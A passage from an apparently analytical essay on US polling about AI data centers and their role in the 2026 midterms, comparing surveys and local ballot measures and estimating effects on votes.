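When a pollster repeats the same question with the same kind of sample, $q$ is about the same both times and cancels out of the calculated change. It doesn't cancel out if the questions differ. Annenberg's own series shows a 12-point rise in opposition from March to the summer, but comparing Gallup's 71 percent in March with Annenberg's 61 percent in the summer gives a 10-point fall.

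HotHardware made this mistake in the other direction, writing that opposition had grown from about 47 percent in late 2025 to roughly 70 percent in Gallup's March survey. Gallup had never asked the question before March, so the earlier figure must come from a different survey. A 23-point rise in three or four months would be about twice as fast as any rise the repeated surveys found.

Two polls by the same pollster can't show growth in opposition if they ask different questions. Stockton University's *AI and Data Centers* reports that 56 percent of respondents in April favored a local ban on data centers, with "not sure" available as an answer. In Stockton's October poll, 65 percent opposed a data center in their town. Someone can oppose a data center without wanting to ban all of them, so the nine-point difference doesn't measure growth.

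Even within one series, the apparent speed of growth depends on whether neutral respondents are counted. Opposition in Emerson's survey rose 21 points among all respondents, but 14 points, from 56 percent (42 / 75) to 70 percent, when neutral respondents are left out. Many people who moved from neutral to opposed may already have been leaning that way, and a poll without a neutral option would have counted them as opponents from the start. This may be why Gallup's March figure was already so close to the November exit poll's.

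### The reasons people gave

People most often cite higher electricity bills when they choose from a list, but environmental concerns when they answer in their own words. Lundry reports the list results from TrueDot's late-October survey of 1,952 registered voters. The open-ended results come from Gallup's April follow-up survey of its panel and the UMass researchers' article in Talking Points Memo.

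| Survey | How people answered | Main worries |
|---|---|---|
| TrueDot, October | Named worries | Electricity bills 23%, harms from AI 15%, strain on the grid 15%, water use 13% |
| Gallup, April | Opponents' own words | Use of resources about 50% (including water 18%, energy 18%), pollution 16% |
| UMass, August | Own words | Environment 28%, quality of life 15% |

The question format may explain much of the difference. A list splits environmental worries into water, energy and pollution but offers "electricity bills" as a single answer. It can also remind people of bills they might not have mentioned otherwise.

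OpenAI paid for the TrueDot survey, but the result doesn't look tilted in its favor. The company would presumably prefer people to worry about bills, which companies can offer to pay, rather than about AI itself. TrueDot's 15 percent for harms from AI is close to the 14 percent of opponents who expressed generally negative views of AI in Gallup's follow-up (The Washington Times, 2026). Annenberg found almost the same level of opposition among heavy users of AI (60 percent) and people who had not used it in the past month (64 percent).

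In the polls, noise is mostly one complaint among several. Gallup counted it as a form of pollution, and a UMass respondent listed it alongside energy and the look of the site.

Concern about electric bills was widespread. In University of Houston polling that Lundry cites, 76 percent of Texas voters expected a new local data center to raise their bill. In December 2025, Change Research found that 88 percent of voters were at least somewhat concerned about data centers' effect on energy prices, and 83 percent were concerned about grid reliability.

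But a worry that nearly everyone shares can't explain why some people oppose a data center and others don't. Gallup found that 78 percent of adults who worried about environmental quality opposed a local data center, compared with 52 percent of those who did not, a gap of 26 points. The gap between people who did and did not worry about the availability and cost of energy was only 8 points. Harvard's Salata Institute similarly found, in a November 2025 survey of 1,000 Americans, that expected effects on local quality of life mattered more to people's views than electricity prices.

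Americans were also more concerned about AI's environmental effects in September than a year earlier, according to an AP-NORC poll reported by PBS News. This fits the rise in opposition, although people who had turned against data centers for other reasons might also have become more willing to agree that the centers harm the environment.

The University of Virginia survey suggests that paying people's higher bills would not win over most opponents. People who did not support a local data center were asked what one-time tax rebate would change their minds, and the median answer was $10,000. That would cover a $25 monthly increase in a household's bill for 33 years. Respondents may have named a high figure to leave room for negotiation, but the 22 percent who wanted more than $1 million seem more likely to have been refusing.

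Some of the anger was about who makes the decision. In TrueDot's survey, 28 percent said that politicians not listening had affected their vote, compared with 23 percent who cited the facilities themselves. A developer that offers cheaper power or quieter cooling may still face residents who object to having had no say.

### Do data centers raise household bills?

In early 2026, the evidence on whether data centers raise electricity prices was mixed and varied by region. A large new customer can raise everyone's bills if the grid needs more power plants and lines to serve it, but it can also lower them by paying part of the cost of existing equipment. Plautz and Marshall cite a report from the consulting firm Charles River Associates, which found that data centers had not yet driven up prices nationally but linked them to higher power prices in PJM, the grid that covers parts of the Midwest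 and the Mid-Atlantic. US electricity prices rose 6.7 percent in 2025, faster than inflation, partly because of extreme weather and repairs to old infrastructure.

Public opinion didn't follow this regional pattern closely. New Jersey is in PJM, so voters there had some reason to blame data centers for their bills. The director of the Fairleigh Dickinson University poll said they blamed them "rightly or wrongly" (Friedman, 2026, *Most NJ voters want temporary halt to building data centers, poll finds*). Most of Texas has a separate grid, yet three-quarters of Texas voters expected a local data center to cost them money. They could still be right, since the Charles River finding covered price increases up to early 2026, when the largest projects were not yet running.

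## Did local votes on data centers match the polls?

On 3 November, voters in ten states decided more than 40 local measures on data centers. The side seeking to block, limit or delay data centers lost only one, and its typical share of the vote was close to the exit poll's 76 percent. This match is weaker confirmation of the poll than it seems, because the places that voted were not a random sample and most of the ballot questions differed from the pollsters'.

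### Forty-one measures or 47

The election reference site Ballotpedia counted 40 wins for the side favoring restrictions in 41 local ballot measures (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures*). Voters approved 27 measures that limited or opposed data centers and defeated 13 that would have allowed or supported them. Talking Points Memo incorrectly described this as 40 restrictions passing.

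Lundry counted 46 wins in 47. The two lists overlap heavily, since Lundry's tracker, Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), started partly from Ballotpedia's list and added measures from election offices and local news. Sorting Ballotpedia's measures into Lundry's categories shows where the other six probably came from:

| Type of measure | Ballotpedia | Lundry |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory questions | 9 | 10 |
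| Votes on a specific project or site | 6 | 6 |
| Full or partial bans | 17 | 18 |
| Moratoriums | 3 | 7 |
| Procedural rules | 5 | 5 |
| Conditions on tax breaks | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 41 | 47 |

Maine accounts for most of the difference. Eight towns there approved temporary or permanent bans (O'Connor, *8 more Maine towns adopt data center bans in lopsided elections*, 2026), but Ballotpedia listed only four Maine measures. These votes are easy to miss because the state doesn't publish results for local questions. Wiscasset, for example, released its own result, 1,363 to 712 for a moratorium (Boothbay Register, *Wiscasset voting*, 2026).

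Political Wire's *One Town in America Voted in Favor of Data Centers* (2026) quotes a third total, 45, from *Fortune*. That number probably comes from Lundry's list before the count was complete. At one point the tracker showed 44 wins, one loss and two undecided contests, according to The VW Independent's *Data centers go 0-for-21 on the ballot* (2026).

Across all 47 measures, the restricting side won about 73 percent of roughly 260,000 votes. Based on Lundry's averages by type, the simple average across measures, which counts a village the same as a city, was also about 73 percent, so large and small places voted much alike. The median was higher, at 77 percent, because a few low results pulled the average down. All these figures are unofficial, and some ballots were still uncounted when Lundry published them.

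### Wilmington, Morgan County, Alhambra and Harwood

Wilmington, Ohio, had four of the 47 measures. After the city council approved four rezonings for a $6 billion data center in February, residents petitioned for a public vote on each one. They needed 1,122 valid signatures, or 35 percent of the city's turnout in the last election for governor, and filed 1,529 (Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*). Turnout in that election was therefore about 3,200, and the number of signatures filed was almost half that.

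The developer's deal reportedly failed over the summer, yet about 80 percent of voters still rejected all four rezonings. The threat of imminent construction can't have been their only reason. Some may have wanted to overrule the council or keep the next developer out.

In a countywide vote in Morgan County, Illinois, 88 percent of more than 10,000 ballots favored restrictions on data centers. Two local groups had petitioned for the question after neighboring Sangamon County approved a project on the county line, according to WLDS's *Nov Ref on Data Centers?* (2026). As of September, Morgan County itself had no formal proposal to consider (WLDS's *Morgan County data center moratorium end drawing near* (2026)).

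The nonbinding question asked whether the county should restrict data centers, so the 88 percent result does not measure local opposition to them. A county commissioner pointed out before the vote that the question did not ask whether people supported data centers (Capitol City Now's *Morgan County voters to weigh in on data center restrictions* (2026)). Someone who would welcome a data center with noise limits could easily have voted yes. The result is more comparable to the 78 percent in the USC survey who wanted more regulation of data centers than to the exit poll's 76 percent.

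Alhambra, California, a city of 80,000 outside Los Angeles, is a better comparison because its measure was an outright ban. The city added it to the ballot in July (Gile, 2026, *Alhambra adds measure seeking to ban data centers to November ballot*). Lundry gives an incomplete count in which 83 percent had voted for the ban. Local opposition to data centers may have been even higher, since not every opponent wants a ban.

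The side favoring restrictions lost only in Harwood, North Dakota, by 325 votes to 105. The measure would have required an independent technical review, at least one public hearing and written findings before the city approved a large industrial project. It would not have affected the multibillion-dollar data center that Applied Digital was already building there, according to *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* (Greenwood, 2026).

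Mayor Blake Hankey, who opposed the measure, said it would have applied to other businesses too and would have cost too much for a city of Harwood's size. The regional chamber of commerce and a group of residents paid for mailers against it. Michael Swartz, who campaigned for it, complained that a rewritten ballot summary made the proposal sound more burdensome, and said a voter who read only the summary would have had good reason to vote no (Minot Daily News' *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote* (2026)). Both sides' explanations for the result have little to do with wanting a data center. The vote is therefore poor evidence that Harwood voters were friendlier to data centers than voters elsewhere, though they may have been.

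### Which questions got the biggest majorities

Lundry gives the restricting side's average share for each type of measure:

| Type of measure | Number | Average for the restricting side |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory questions | 10 | 81% |
| Votes on a specific project or site | 6 | 79% |
| Bans on data centers of any size | 4 | 78% |
| Moratoriums, all in Maine | 7 | 74% |
| Bans above a size or power limit | 14 | 71% |
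| Procedural rules | 5 | 51% |

The remaining measure, in Perry, Ohio, requires large data centers that seek certain tax breaks to post a bond first. It passed with 87 percent of the vote.

Lundry concludes that people vote against a data center they can picture but split closely on abstract procedures. Lundry also argues that having the words "data center" on the ballot increased support for restrictions, because the side favoring them averaged 76 percent on the 38 measures that used those words and 64 percent on the nine that did not.

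The second argument is doubtful. Five of those nine measures were the procedural rules, so the other four must have averaged about

$$\frac{9\times 64-5\times 51}{4}\approx 80$$

percent. They were probably the four Wilmington rezonings, where the restricting side got about 80 percent. People in Wilmington knew what they were voting on without seeing the words on the ballot.

Being able to picture a data center doesn't fully explain the results either. In Sprigg Township, Ohio, a developer planned a data center at an old power plant, and residents could get a say over it only by adopting zoning. Voters had a real project to picture, but zoning would also restrict what their neighbors could do with their own land. It passed with 53 percent of 627 ballots, the narrowest result of the night.

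The more important difference may be whether a rule applies only to data centers. Grove City, Ohio, voted to require a public vote on any development that exceeds certain limits on land, power or water use, but the measure got only 55 percent. Perry's bond requirement is just as technical, but it applies only to data centers and got 87 percent. Morgan County's question was also only about data centers and got 88 percent, even though, like Perry's measure, it would still let companies build them.

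Any pattern in these averages is tentative because the groups are small. Without Harwood, the average for procedural rules rises from 51 to 57 percent. The six votes on specific projects came from only three communities, and four of those votes were in Wilmington. Sources also classify the measures differently. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, lists five outright bans in Ohio, while Ballotpedia counts three.

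Each question also went to different voters. Bans on all data centers did better than bans on large ones only, 78 percent to 71, even though anyone who wants a total ban should presumably prefer a partial ban to none. The towns that voted on total bans were probably more hostile to data centers to begin with, and differences between towns could also explain other gaps in the table. Stockton University's New Jersey poll is better evidence that distance matters, because it covered all three distances in one survey.

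Whether a question required a "yes" or a "no" to restrict data centers may also have mattered. In 13 of the 16 advisory and project votes, restricting them meant voting "no", which may have attracted unsure voters. But the restricting side also did well when it needed a "yes". In Bloomington, Illinois, 77.5 percent voted yes to a moratorium on the largest data centers, while in Joliet nearly 80 percent voted no to the city council approving data centers for AI (Miller, 2026, *Voters overwhelmingly reject data centers in local referenda*).

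### How well the votes support the 76 percent

These results avoid some of the main weaknesses of polls. They include everyone who voted on the question, so they don't depend on who agrees to an interview, and many of the measures had legal force. The votes also took place on the day of the midterms, when most people had other reasons to vote. A special election about a data center might have attracted mainly its opponents.

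However, measures usually reach the ballot in places that already have a proposed project or organized opponents. In June, a company proposed a gas plant in Upper Sandusky, Ohio, to power a data center next door. Angela Huffman, a farmer who helped collect signatures against it, told the *Ohio Capital Journal* that people already knew about the issue and the organizers only had to reach them in time. Nearly 77 percent then voted to ban data centers in the city. In Bloomington, just over 100 residents at a township meeting voted unanimously to put the moratorium question on the ballot.

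Organized campaigns also concentrated the votes in a few states. Ohio had 21 of the 47 measures, and nine communities there passed initiatives modeled on one proposed amendment to the state constitution.

If opposition was 10 points higher in the communities that voted than in the country as a whole, the median local result of 77 percent would correspond to 67 percent nationally. That is closer to the University of Massachusetts poll's 65 percent than to the exit poll's 76 percent. The local votes therefore can't show which poll was more accurate.

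Some places with strong opposition never got to vote. In Mason, Michigan, the council repealed its data center ordinance after opponents petitioned against it, so no referendum was needed. In Independence, Missouri, a judge ruled residents could not force a vote on tax incentives for a data center. But in Joplin, Missouri, organizers collected only about 2,800 of the roughly 5,000 signatures they needed. Because petitions like Joplin's fail before a vote, the measures that did reach the ballot look more popular than such measures would be everywhere.

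Some evidence suggests that the communities that voted were not very unusual. In an October poll by Bowling Green State University that Trapnell cites, 71 percent of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data centers. Average support for local bans on data centers above a size or power limit was also 71 percent, and most of those votes were in Ohio. The questions were different, so the exact match is a coincidence, but hostility to data centers was clearly common across the state.

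Opposition did not always depend on a nearby project. Morgan County was one example, and the town of Dover-Foxcroft, Maine, was another. O'Connor (2026) reported in *Why this conservative Maine town is trying to ban data centers* that the town was considering a six-month ban in September even though a data center was unlikely to come there.

If the exit poll were wrong and only half of US voters opposed a local data center, opposition in the places that held local votes would have to be about 27 points higher than in the country as a whole to produce a median of 77 percent. That gap seems too large, given the Ohio poll. The local votes are good evidence that a clear majority of voters opposed local data centers, but weak evidence that the majority was as large as 76 percent.

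According to Mills, Nathaniel Persily said at the *Newsweek* webinar that the areas that voted for restrictions showed little difference between Democrats and Republicans, "at least in their votes". The results show only how Democratic and Republican areas voted as a whole, and most areas have many voters from both parties. The exit poll's 25-point gap between Democrats and Republicans would therefore make only a few points' difference between most areas, which is compatible with Persily's observation.

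A statewide vote would be a better test because it would include communities with no project and no organized opponents. The group Conserve Ohio wants one in 2027, on an amendment that would ban data centers using more than 25 megawatts. But record turnout in November has made it harder to get the amendment on the ballot, because Ohio bases the required number of signatures on the vote for governor (Kasler, 2026, *2026 vote will impact potential ballot issue to ban big data centers*).

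## Did data centers change how people voted?

Voters in a few dozen places could decide data center questions directly, while everyone else had to choose between candidates who also differed on many other issues. Data centers probably moved some of those votes toward Democrats and may have tipped a few close races, but nobody has measured how many. Survey estimates of how many voters cared about the issue range from 1 to 71 percent.

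### Rating an issue or choosing one

According to Lundry, 56 percent of voters in NBC's exit poll said AI and data centers had been crucial (23 percent) or a major factor (33 percent) when they chose a candidate for Congress. The AP Voter Poll's figure of about 1 in 4 is lower because it counts only the "crucial" answers from the same survey.

Far fewer voters chose data centers when polls made them name a single top issue. In TrueDot's late-October survey, 3 percent chose them, ranking them 14th of 15 issues. An October NBC poll, separate from the exit poll, also found 3 percent. After the election, Cygnal found that AI came last among the factors that drove people's votes, at 1 percent, Buchanan said in the *Newsweek* webinar that Mills covered.

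Polls showed the same split months earlier. In May, Napolitan News (2026) polled 1,000 registered voters, and 26 percent called candidates' views on data centers very important to their vote, while 45 percent called them somewhat important. In June, Echelon Insights (2026) asked voters for their first and second choices from a list of 16 issues. AI was the first choice of 1 percent and the second choice of 3 percent, compared with 29 and 17 percent for the cost of living.

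| Survey | Subject | Type of question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Napolitan News, May | Candidates' views on data centers | Rate it | 71% very or somewhat important |
| NBC exit poll | AI and data centers | Rate it | 56% crucial or major |
| AP Voter Poll | AI data centers | Rate it | About 25% crucial |
| NBC poll, October | AI data centers | Choose one | 3% |
| TrueDot, October | Data centers | Choose one | 3% |
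| Echelon Insights, June | AI | Choose one | 1% |
| Cygnal, after the election | AI | Choose one | 1% |

Suppose voter $i$ gives issue $j$ a weight of $w_{ij}$, and call data centers issue $d$. A rating question counts the voters for whom data centers pass some threshold $t$. A choose-one question counts only those for whom data centers outweigh everything else:

$$w_{id}\ge t\qquad\text{versus}\qquad w_{id}>w_{ij}\ \text{for every other issue } j$$

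A voter who rates the importance of the cost of living at 10, corruption at 9 and data centers at 8 might call all three crucial, but would choose only the cost of living if asked to pick one issue.

Ninety percent of NBC's respondents called government corruption crucial or major, 89 percent the cost of living, 74 percent the war in Iran, 73 percent immigration enforcement and 56 percent AI and data centers. These shares add up to 382 percent, so the average voter gave one of the top two ratings to nearly four of the five issues. At least 45 percent of voters (56 + 89 − 100) gave one to both the cost of living and AI and data centers, which is at least four-fifths of those who cited AI and data centers.

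Choose-one questions err in the opposite direction, because their low figures leave out people for whom data centers were part of a bigger grievance. Someone who blames a data center for a higher electric bill has to pick either data centers or the cost of living, and will probably pick the cost of living because it is broader. Someone angry about tax breaks for developers might pick corruption.

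Neither kind of question measures how many votes changed. A lifelong Democrat can consider data centers crucial and still vote Democratic as usual. A voter who cares most about prices but thinks both parties are equally bad on them might choose a candidate because of a data center, even if it is only their third most important issue.

### TrueDot's split-sample experiment

TrueDot tested how much question wording changes the share of people who report an influence on their vote. It randomly split 1,952 registered voters in half. It asked one half how much candidates' positions on data centers influenced their vote, and 57 percent said "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and asked only those who said yes how much. Of everyone in that half, 33 percent reported an influence.

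Chance can't explain a 24-point gap. With about 976 people in each half, the margin of error on the difference is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.57\times0.43}{976}+\frac{0.33\times0.67}{976}}\approx 0.043$$

or about 4 points, and perhaps 5 after allowing for weighting. Because TrueDot assigned people at random, the two halves should have held much the same views, so the difference comes from the questions.

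"How much did it influence you?" suggests some influence, and "some" is an easy answer for a person who has never thought about it. A yes-or-no question makes "no" just as easy. Lundry concludes that many people will say an issue influenced them somewhat unless a pollster first lets them say it didn't matter.

That seems right, but 33 percent isn't necessarily the true figure. Someone whom data centers influenced slightly might answer "no", as might people who take many surveys and have learned that "yes" often leads to more questions. The experiment shows that self-reported influence is unreliable, but it can't show which version is closer to the truth, because nobody knows how these people would have voted if data centers had never come up.

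OpenAI paid for the survey and benefits if politicians think data centers matter little to voters. It could have influenced which questions TrueDot asked or which results TrueDot published, but a sponsor can't easily fake a difference between two random halves of the sample that answered in the same week.

NBC's 56 percent is close to the 57 percent who reported an influence when TrueDot asked directly. If NBC's question had the same weakness, letting voters first say that data centers made no difference would have reduced its figure to about 32 percent. The figures for corruption and the cost of living might also have dropped, but TrueDot's experiment didn't cover them. The experiment therefore gives little reason to doubt the order in which NBC's voters ranked the issues.

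### The argument that data centers helped Democrats

After the November 2025 elections, Fortune (2025) wrote that the results suggested data centers had mattered to voters, but noted that no exit polls yet showed whether people had data centers in mind when they voted.

Christian Britschgi argued from the exit poll that they did in *It Was a Data Center Election After All*, published in the libertarian magazine Reason the day after the midterms. The conclusion was unwelcome to Britschgi, who likes data centers and thinks the backlash is a moral panic. Britschgi's main evidence is the 56 percent. Britschgi also argues that 3 percent naming data centers as their top issue is a lot for something nobody would have named in 2024, and that anger about data centers added to the wider anger about prices.

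University of Massachusetts researchers wrote in Talking Points Memo that Republicans' ties to an unpopular industry "may have contributed" to the party's poor results. That claim is more cautious than the article's headline, which says the backlash helped Democrats win. The researchers' August survey found a large potential audience for attacks on data centers, but it can't show how anyone voted in November.

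Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) lists 15 defeated House Republicans, 13 of whom were AI boosters according to the magazine's earlier scoring of every member of Congress from AI skeptic to AI booster. For the Senate, it says that "two of the five" defeated Republicans were boosters, "or 60 percent". Two of five is 40 percent. The 60 percent figure probably includes Darlene Graham of South Carolina, who did not have a booster score but took $4.5 million from the industry and lost to Annie Andrews after heavy advertising about data centers.

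The House figure means little without a comparison. If 87 percent of the Republicans who kept similar seats were also boosters, then being a booster made no difference. *Newsweek* doesn't say what percentage of them were. It also published the list the day after the election, when some races were still uncounted. Its scores cover AI policy generally, including safety and jobs, and it found the two parties close on everything except data centers.

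Other writers looked at which candidates won. Canary Media's *Voters gave a big middle finger to data centers* (2026) says that Democrats who campaigned on reining in data centers swept their races. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) says that Democrats with hard-line positions won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, where developers have been especially active. But Democrats won almost everywhere. Garofalo's *The Data Center Revolt Foretold the Election Results* (2026) reports that they also took the governorships of Iowa and Nevada from Republicans.

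The size of the landslide also weakens arguments from single districts. Aronoff (2026), in *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?*, cites a surprise Democratic win in New Jersey's 2nd congressional district as a sign of the data center issue's power. But by Aronoff's count, the party had already won 259 House seats, its biggest congressional landslide in half a century. A party that wins by that much will win some surprising seats without the help of a particular local issue.

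### The argument that the election was about prices

Lundry calls 2026 an "affordability election" in which data centers were the part voters could see. In YouGov's tracking, inflation had been the top issue since 2022, and on the eve of the election it led jobs and the economy by 19 points. When TrueDot asked what Washington should prioritize in 2027, 38 percent picked the economy, 27 percent grocery costs and 10 percent data centers.

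The exit poll supports this reading. Most voters called inflation a hardship, and more said their finances had worsened over two years than improved. Voters who reported hardship and those whose finances had worsened both backed Democrats for the House, according to CBS News. PBS News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026), an AP article, also describes most voters as exhausted and exasperated by Trump. Even Garofalo, whose newsletter campaigns against corporate subsidies, grants that prices, the Iran war and the usual midterm swing against the president's party were all reasons to expect a Democratic win.

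Campaign professionals disagreed about whether attacks on data centers worked. Britschgi writes that on the eve of the election, Democratic and Republican operatives told the *New York Post* that the attacks were performing poorly, and that candidates began to talk about other things. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) argues that campaigns test a message before they put real money into it, so the more than 130 Democratic campaigns that used this one must have found that it worked. (The report actually counts 125 Democratic campaigns. The larger number is for races, including some where only Republicans used the message.) Tech Oversight campaigns against the big technology companies and wanted Democrats to keep attacking them.

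Campaigns also copy one another and the party's national committees, so the 125 campaigns are not independent tests. But an operative who says a message is failing may only mean that another message tested better.

Cygnal's 1 percent also calls for caution because the option was AI, and people who were angry about a data center may have chosen something else. In August, Cygnal's *What Is a Populist?* (2026) listed data centers among the forces shaping the electorate, along with distrust and economic frustration. Both can be true if data centers mattered mainly as a symbol. Buchanan made a similar point before the election in Real Clear Politics' *Data Center Backlash Becomes September Surprise*, saying that people weren't going to the polls for or against data centers but did want politicians to listen.

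Britschgi and Lundry agree more than their headlines suggest. Both think the anger was largely about bills, but they differ on whether data centers added to it. In Hart's battleground survey, voters blamed data centers most for higher energy prices, ahead of oil and gas companies and Trump, according to NJTODAY.NEWS. Climate Power, which sponsored the survey, had a stake in that answer. Even if it is right, the effect on votes depends on what people with higher bills would have done otherwise. If they would have turned against the party in power anyway, the issue won Democrats no extra votes, but if some would have blamed the weather or the utility company, it did win votes.

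I find Lundry's account more convincing for the country as a whole. ABC News' tables imply a Democratic lead of about 10 points in the House vote. Each voter who switches from one party to the other changes the lead by two votes, so data centers could explain the whole lead only if they made 5 percent of all voters switch. That is more than the 3 percent who called data centers their top issue, and many of them were surely Democrats already. In ABC's tables, only 6 percent of Republicans, or about 2 percent of all voters, chose a Democratic House candidate for any reason.

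But a much smaller effect could still decide a close Senate race.

### Ohio and Texas

Ohio is the best case for data centers having changed how people voted. Sherrod Brown ran ads calling Senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers in Ohio" and another saying Husted had given $2.5 billion to out-of-state corporations and billionaires. Husted had spent years recruiting the industry as lieutenant governor, so the attack had some basis in his record.

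In an August memo, the National Republican Senatorial Committee said that data centers were hurting Husted more than anything else in the race, according to The McDowell News' *Data center politics*. Parties rarely say this about their own candidates, and the committee probably had good polling. Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026) reported that the committee also privately warned AI companies that a Husted loss could weaken support for data centers nationwide. If the committee wanted the industry's help, it had a reason to exaggerate the danger.

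Brown won by about five points, so a tie would have required 2.5 percent of Ohio's voters to choose Husted instead. Whether data centers could plausibly have changed that many votes depends on how many voters cared about them. If 3 percent of Ohioans ranked data centers as their top issue, the issue would have had to change the votes of five in six of them. If 23 percent considered it crucial, it would have had to change the votes of only about one in nine. Both percentages are national, and Ohioans may have cared more because they had heard about data centers all year.

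Comparing Brown's result with Ohio's usual partisan lean gives another rough check. In 2024 Trump won the country by 1.5 points and Ohio by 11.2, so the state was about 10 points more Republican than the nation. Democrats led by about 10 points nationally in 2026, so a typical Democrat should have roughly tied in Ohio, and Brown did five points better than that.

That could be the effect of data centers, but Brown had always done better than other Democrats in Ohio. In 2024, when data centers were not yet an issue, he lost by 3.6 points while Kamala Harris lost the state by 11.2, a difference of nearly eight points. Brown's usual advantage is enough to explain the 2026 result. It may have been smaller this time because he was no longer the incumbent, and data centers may have made up the loss. This comparison is too crude to rule that out.

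In Texas, Gina Hinojosa beat Governor Greg Abbott after calling the state the "wild west of data centers" and promising to halt new approvals. By the same method, Texas was about 12 points more Republican than the country in 2024, so a typical Democrat would have been expected to lose there by about two points in 2026, and Hinojosa needed to do only slightly better than that to win. Democrats also won the Senate race in Texas, which suggests a broader cause than Hinojosa's campaign. But their candidate, James Talarico, also ran an ad about technology money, so that race doesn't show how a Texas Democrat would have done without the issue.

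### Abbott, Shapiro and the candidates who changed position

Texas Governor Abbott once called his state "the epicenter of AI development". Waldman (2026) writes in *Big tech has itself to blame for the data center backlash* that he reversed course in August, pausing permits until state regulators could audit the effect on electricity, water and local communities. According to Axios, Abbott also pushed to restrict data centers in rural areas and end their tax incentives.

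By November, both candidates for governor of Texas wanted some kind of halt. Voters who rejected Abbott over data centers must have distrusted his change of position or blamed him for what had already been built. That is possible, but the result is harder to read as a verdict on data centers because Abbott had stopped defending them.

In Pennsylvania the parties were reversed. The Republican candidate, Stacy Garrity, accused Governor Josh Shapiro of "rolling out the red carpet" for developers. Some Democrats agreed, including a rural voter who told Fortune (2026) that Shapiro had let data centers take over prime farmland. Shapiro imposed new rules in August and won another term.

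A Republican governor and a Democratic governor had both courted the industry and then turned more skeptical. The Republican lost and the Democrat won. They differed in many other ways, but one would expect this result if party mattered much more than data centers.

Wisconsin fits the same pattern. Francesca Hong, who promised to stop AI data centers, lost the Democratic primary for governor to David Crowley. The Republican nominee, Tom Tiffany, then ran ads against "data center David Crowley". Crowley, who ran his own ad about making big technology companies pay, won in November.

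The reversals do show that politicians feared the issue. Andrew Mamo, an adviser to Democratic campaigns, told the *Newsweek* webinar that Abbott's and Shapiro's moves were signs of growing public resistance, though he acknowledged that he hadn't seen their internal polling. Husted moved as well, sponsoring an unsuccessful bill to keep consumers and small businesses from paying for data centers' grid upgrades.

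When both candidates move toward the public's view on an issue, the issue can change policy a lot while changing few votes. Suppose a tenth of voters will always pick whichever candidate is tougher on data centers. If one candidate supports data centers and the other opposes them, the issue could shift up to 10 percent of the vote. If both promise a pause, those voters have to choose for other reasons, so a small effect on the election would not mean that voters didn't care about data centers.

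### Why Democrats who advertised on data centers did worse

Democrats who featured data centers in their ads tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't, according to an analysis of ad data that Dave Vorland posted on X the day after the election. Britschgi mentions this finding, which seems to count against the issue's importance.

The most likely explanation is where the ads ran. Campaigns spend money in close races, and a Democrat in a safe seat has little reason to advertise. Tech Oversight found messages about technology companies or data centers in 86 percent of toss-up Senate races, every toss-up race for governor, and 74 percent of the Republican-held House districts that Democrats most wanted to win. It found them in only 100 of the 435 House races, and most safe seats were among the other 335.

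An invented example shows how misleading the comparison can be. Suppose data center ads add two points to a Democrat's margin. In a close district, the Democrat would have won by 1 point without them and wins by 3 with them. In a safe district, the Democrat runs no such ads and wins by 30. The advertiser did 27 points worse, although the ads helped:

$$\underbrace{3-30}_{\text{observed gap}}=\underbrace{2}_{\text{effect of the ads}}+\underbrace{(1-30)}_{\text{gap without the ads}}$$

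Britschgi doesn't specify how Vorland measured "worse". Comparing each candidate's gain since the previous election would remove much of this problem, because safe seats start from higher margins. But Republicans also spend most heavily in close races, which could hold down Democratic gains in the same places where the data center ads ran.

Britschgi's own explanation is that Republicans had turned against data centers too, so Democrats couldn't stand out. Tech Oversight's counts allow a partial test. It found 125 Democratic and 28 Republican campaigns using the message in 136 races, so both sides must have used it in about 17:

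| Office | Races | Democrats used it | Republicans used it | Both used it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House | 100 | 91 | 18 | 9 |
| Senate | 17 | 16 | 2 | 1 |
| Governor | 19 | 18 | 8 | 7 |

Convergence between the parties could explain a good deal in the races for governor, where candidates of both parties used the message in 7 of 19. It looks like a weaker explanation for Congress, where most Democrats who used the message faced a Republican who did not. However, a Republican could have changed position without buying an ad about it, and Tech Oversight's monitoring missed streaming television and some stations.

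Estimates of ad spending vary even more than the measures of salience. Tech Oversight cites $60 million for ads on AI and technology companies. Newsweek reports $140 million in anti-data center advertising by Democrats and their allies, and Climate Power cites an AdImpact figure of $234 million for Democrats alone. That last figure is probably the highest partly because it includes the full cost of every ad that mentions AI data centers, even one mostly about grocery prices. None of these totals can show how much effect the message itself had.

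### What would isolate an effect

None of the evidence so far provides a good estimate of how the same people would have voted if data centers had not been an issue. Exit polls rely on voters' guesses about their own reasons, and election results don't separate any effect of data centers from the effects of prices, Trump and the qualities of each candidate.

A campaign could test whether its data center ads change how people vote by choosing at random who sees them. It could randomly split a list of households, then send half an ad about data centers and the other half an equally long ad about health care. Any difference in how the two halves voted, beyond sampling error, would come from the ads. Because the ballot is secret, researchers would have to interview people afterward, or randomly assign one of the ads to each precinct and compare the official counts.

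The effect of one ad is usually small, so the experiment would have to be large. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a one-point difference in a close race, each group would need about

$$\frac{2\times(1.96+0.84)^2\times0.5\times0.5}{0.01^2}\approx 39{,}200$$

people who answer the follow-up survey. That is about 40 times the size of each half of TrueDot's sample. Parties can afford such tests but rarely publish them.

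Researchers can still study the 2026 results without an experiment, by comparing places. They could take precincts near a proposed data center and similar precincts farther away, and see how much the Democratic share of the vote changed in each between 2022 and 2026:

$$(\text{near}_{2026}-\text{near}_{2022})-(\text{far}_{2026}-\text{far}_{2022})$$

If Democrats gained 8 points near data centers and 6 points elsewhere, the estimated effect of living near one would be 2 points. This assumes that both groups would have moved by the same amount if the data centers hadn't been there. That assumption could be wrong because developers don't choose sites at random. For example, they could have favored rural counties where farmers were already turning against the president for other reasons. A better comparison group would be places that a developer had shortlisted but rejected, since those had much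 the same land, power lines and local politics.

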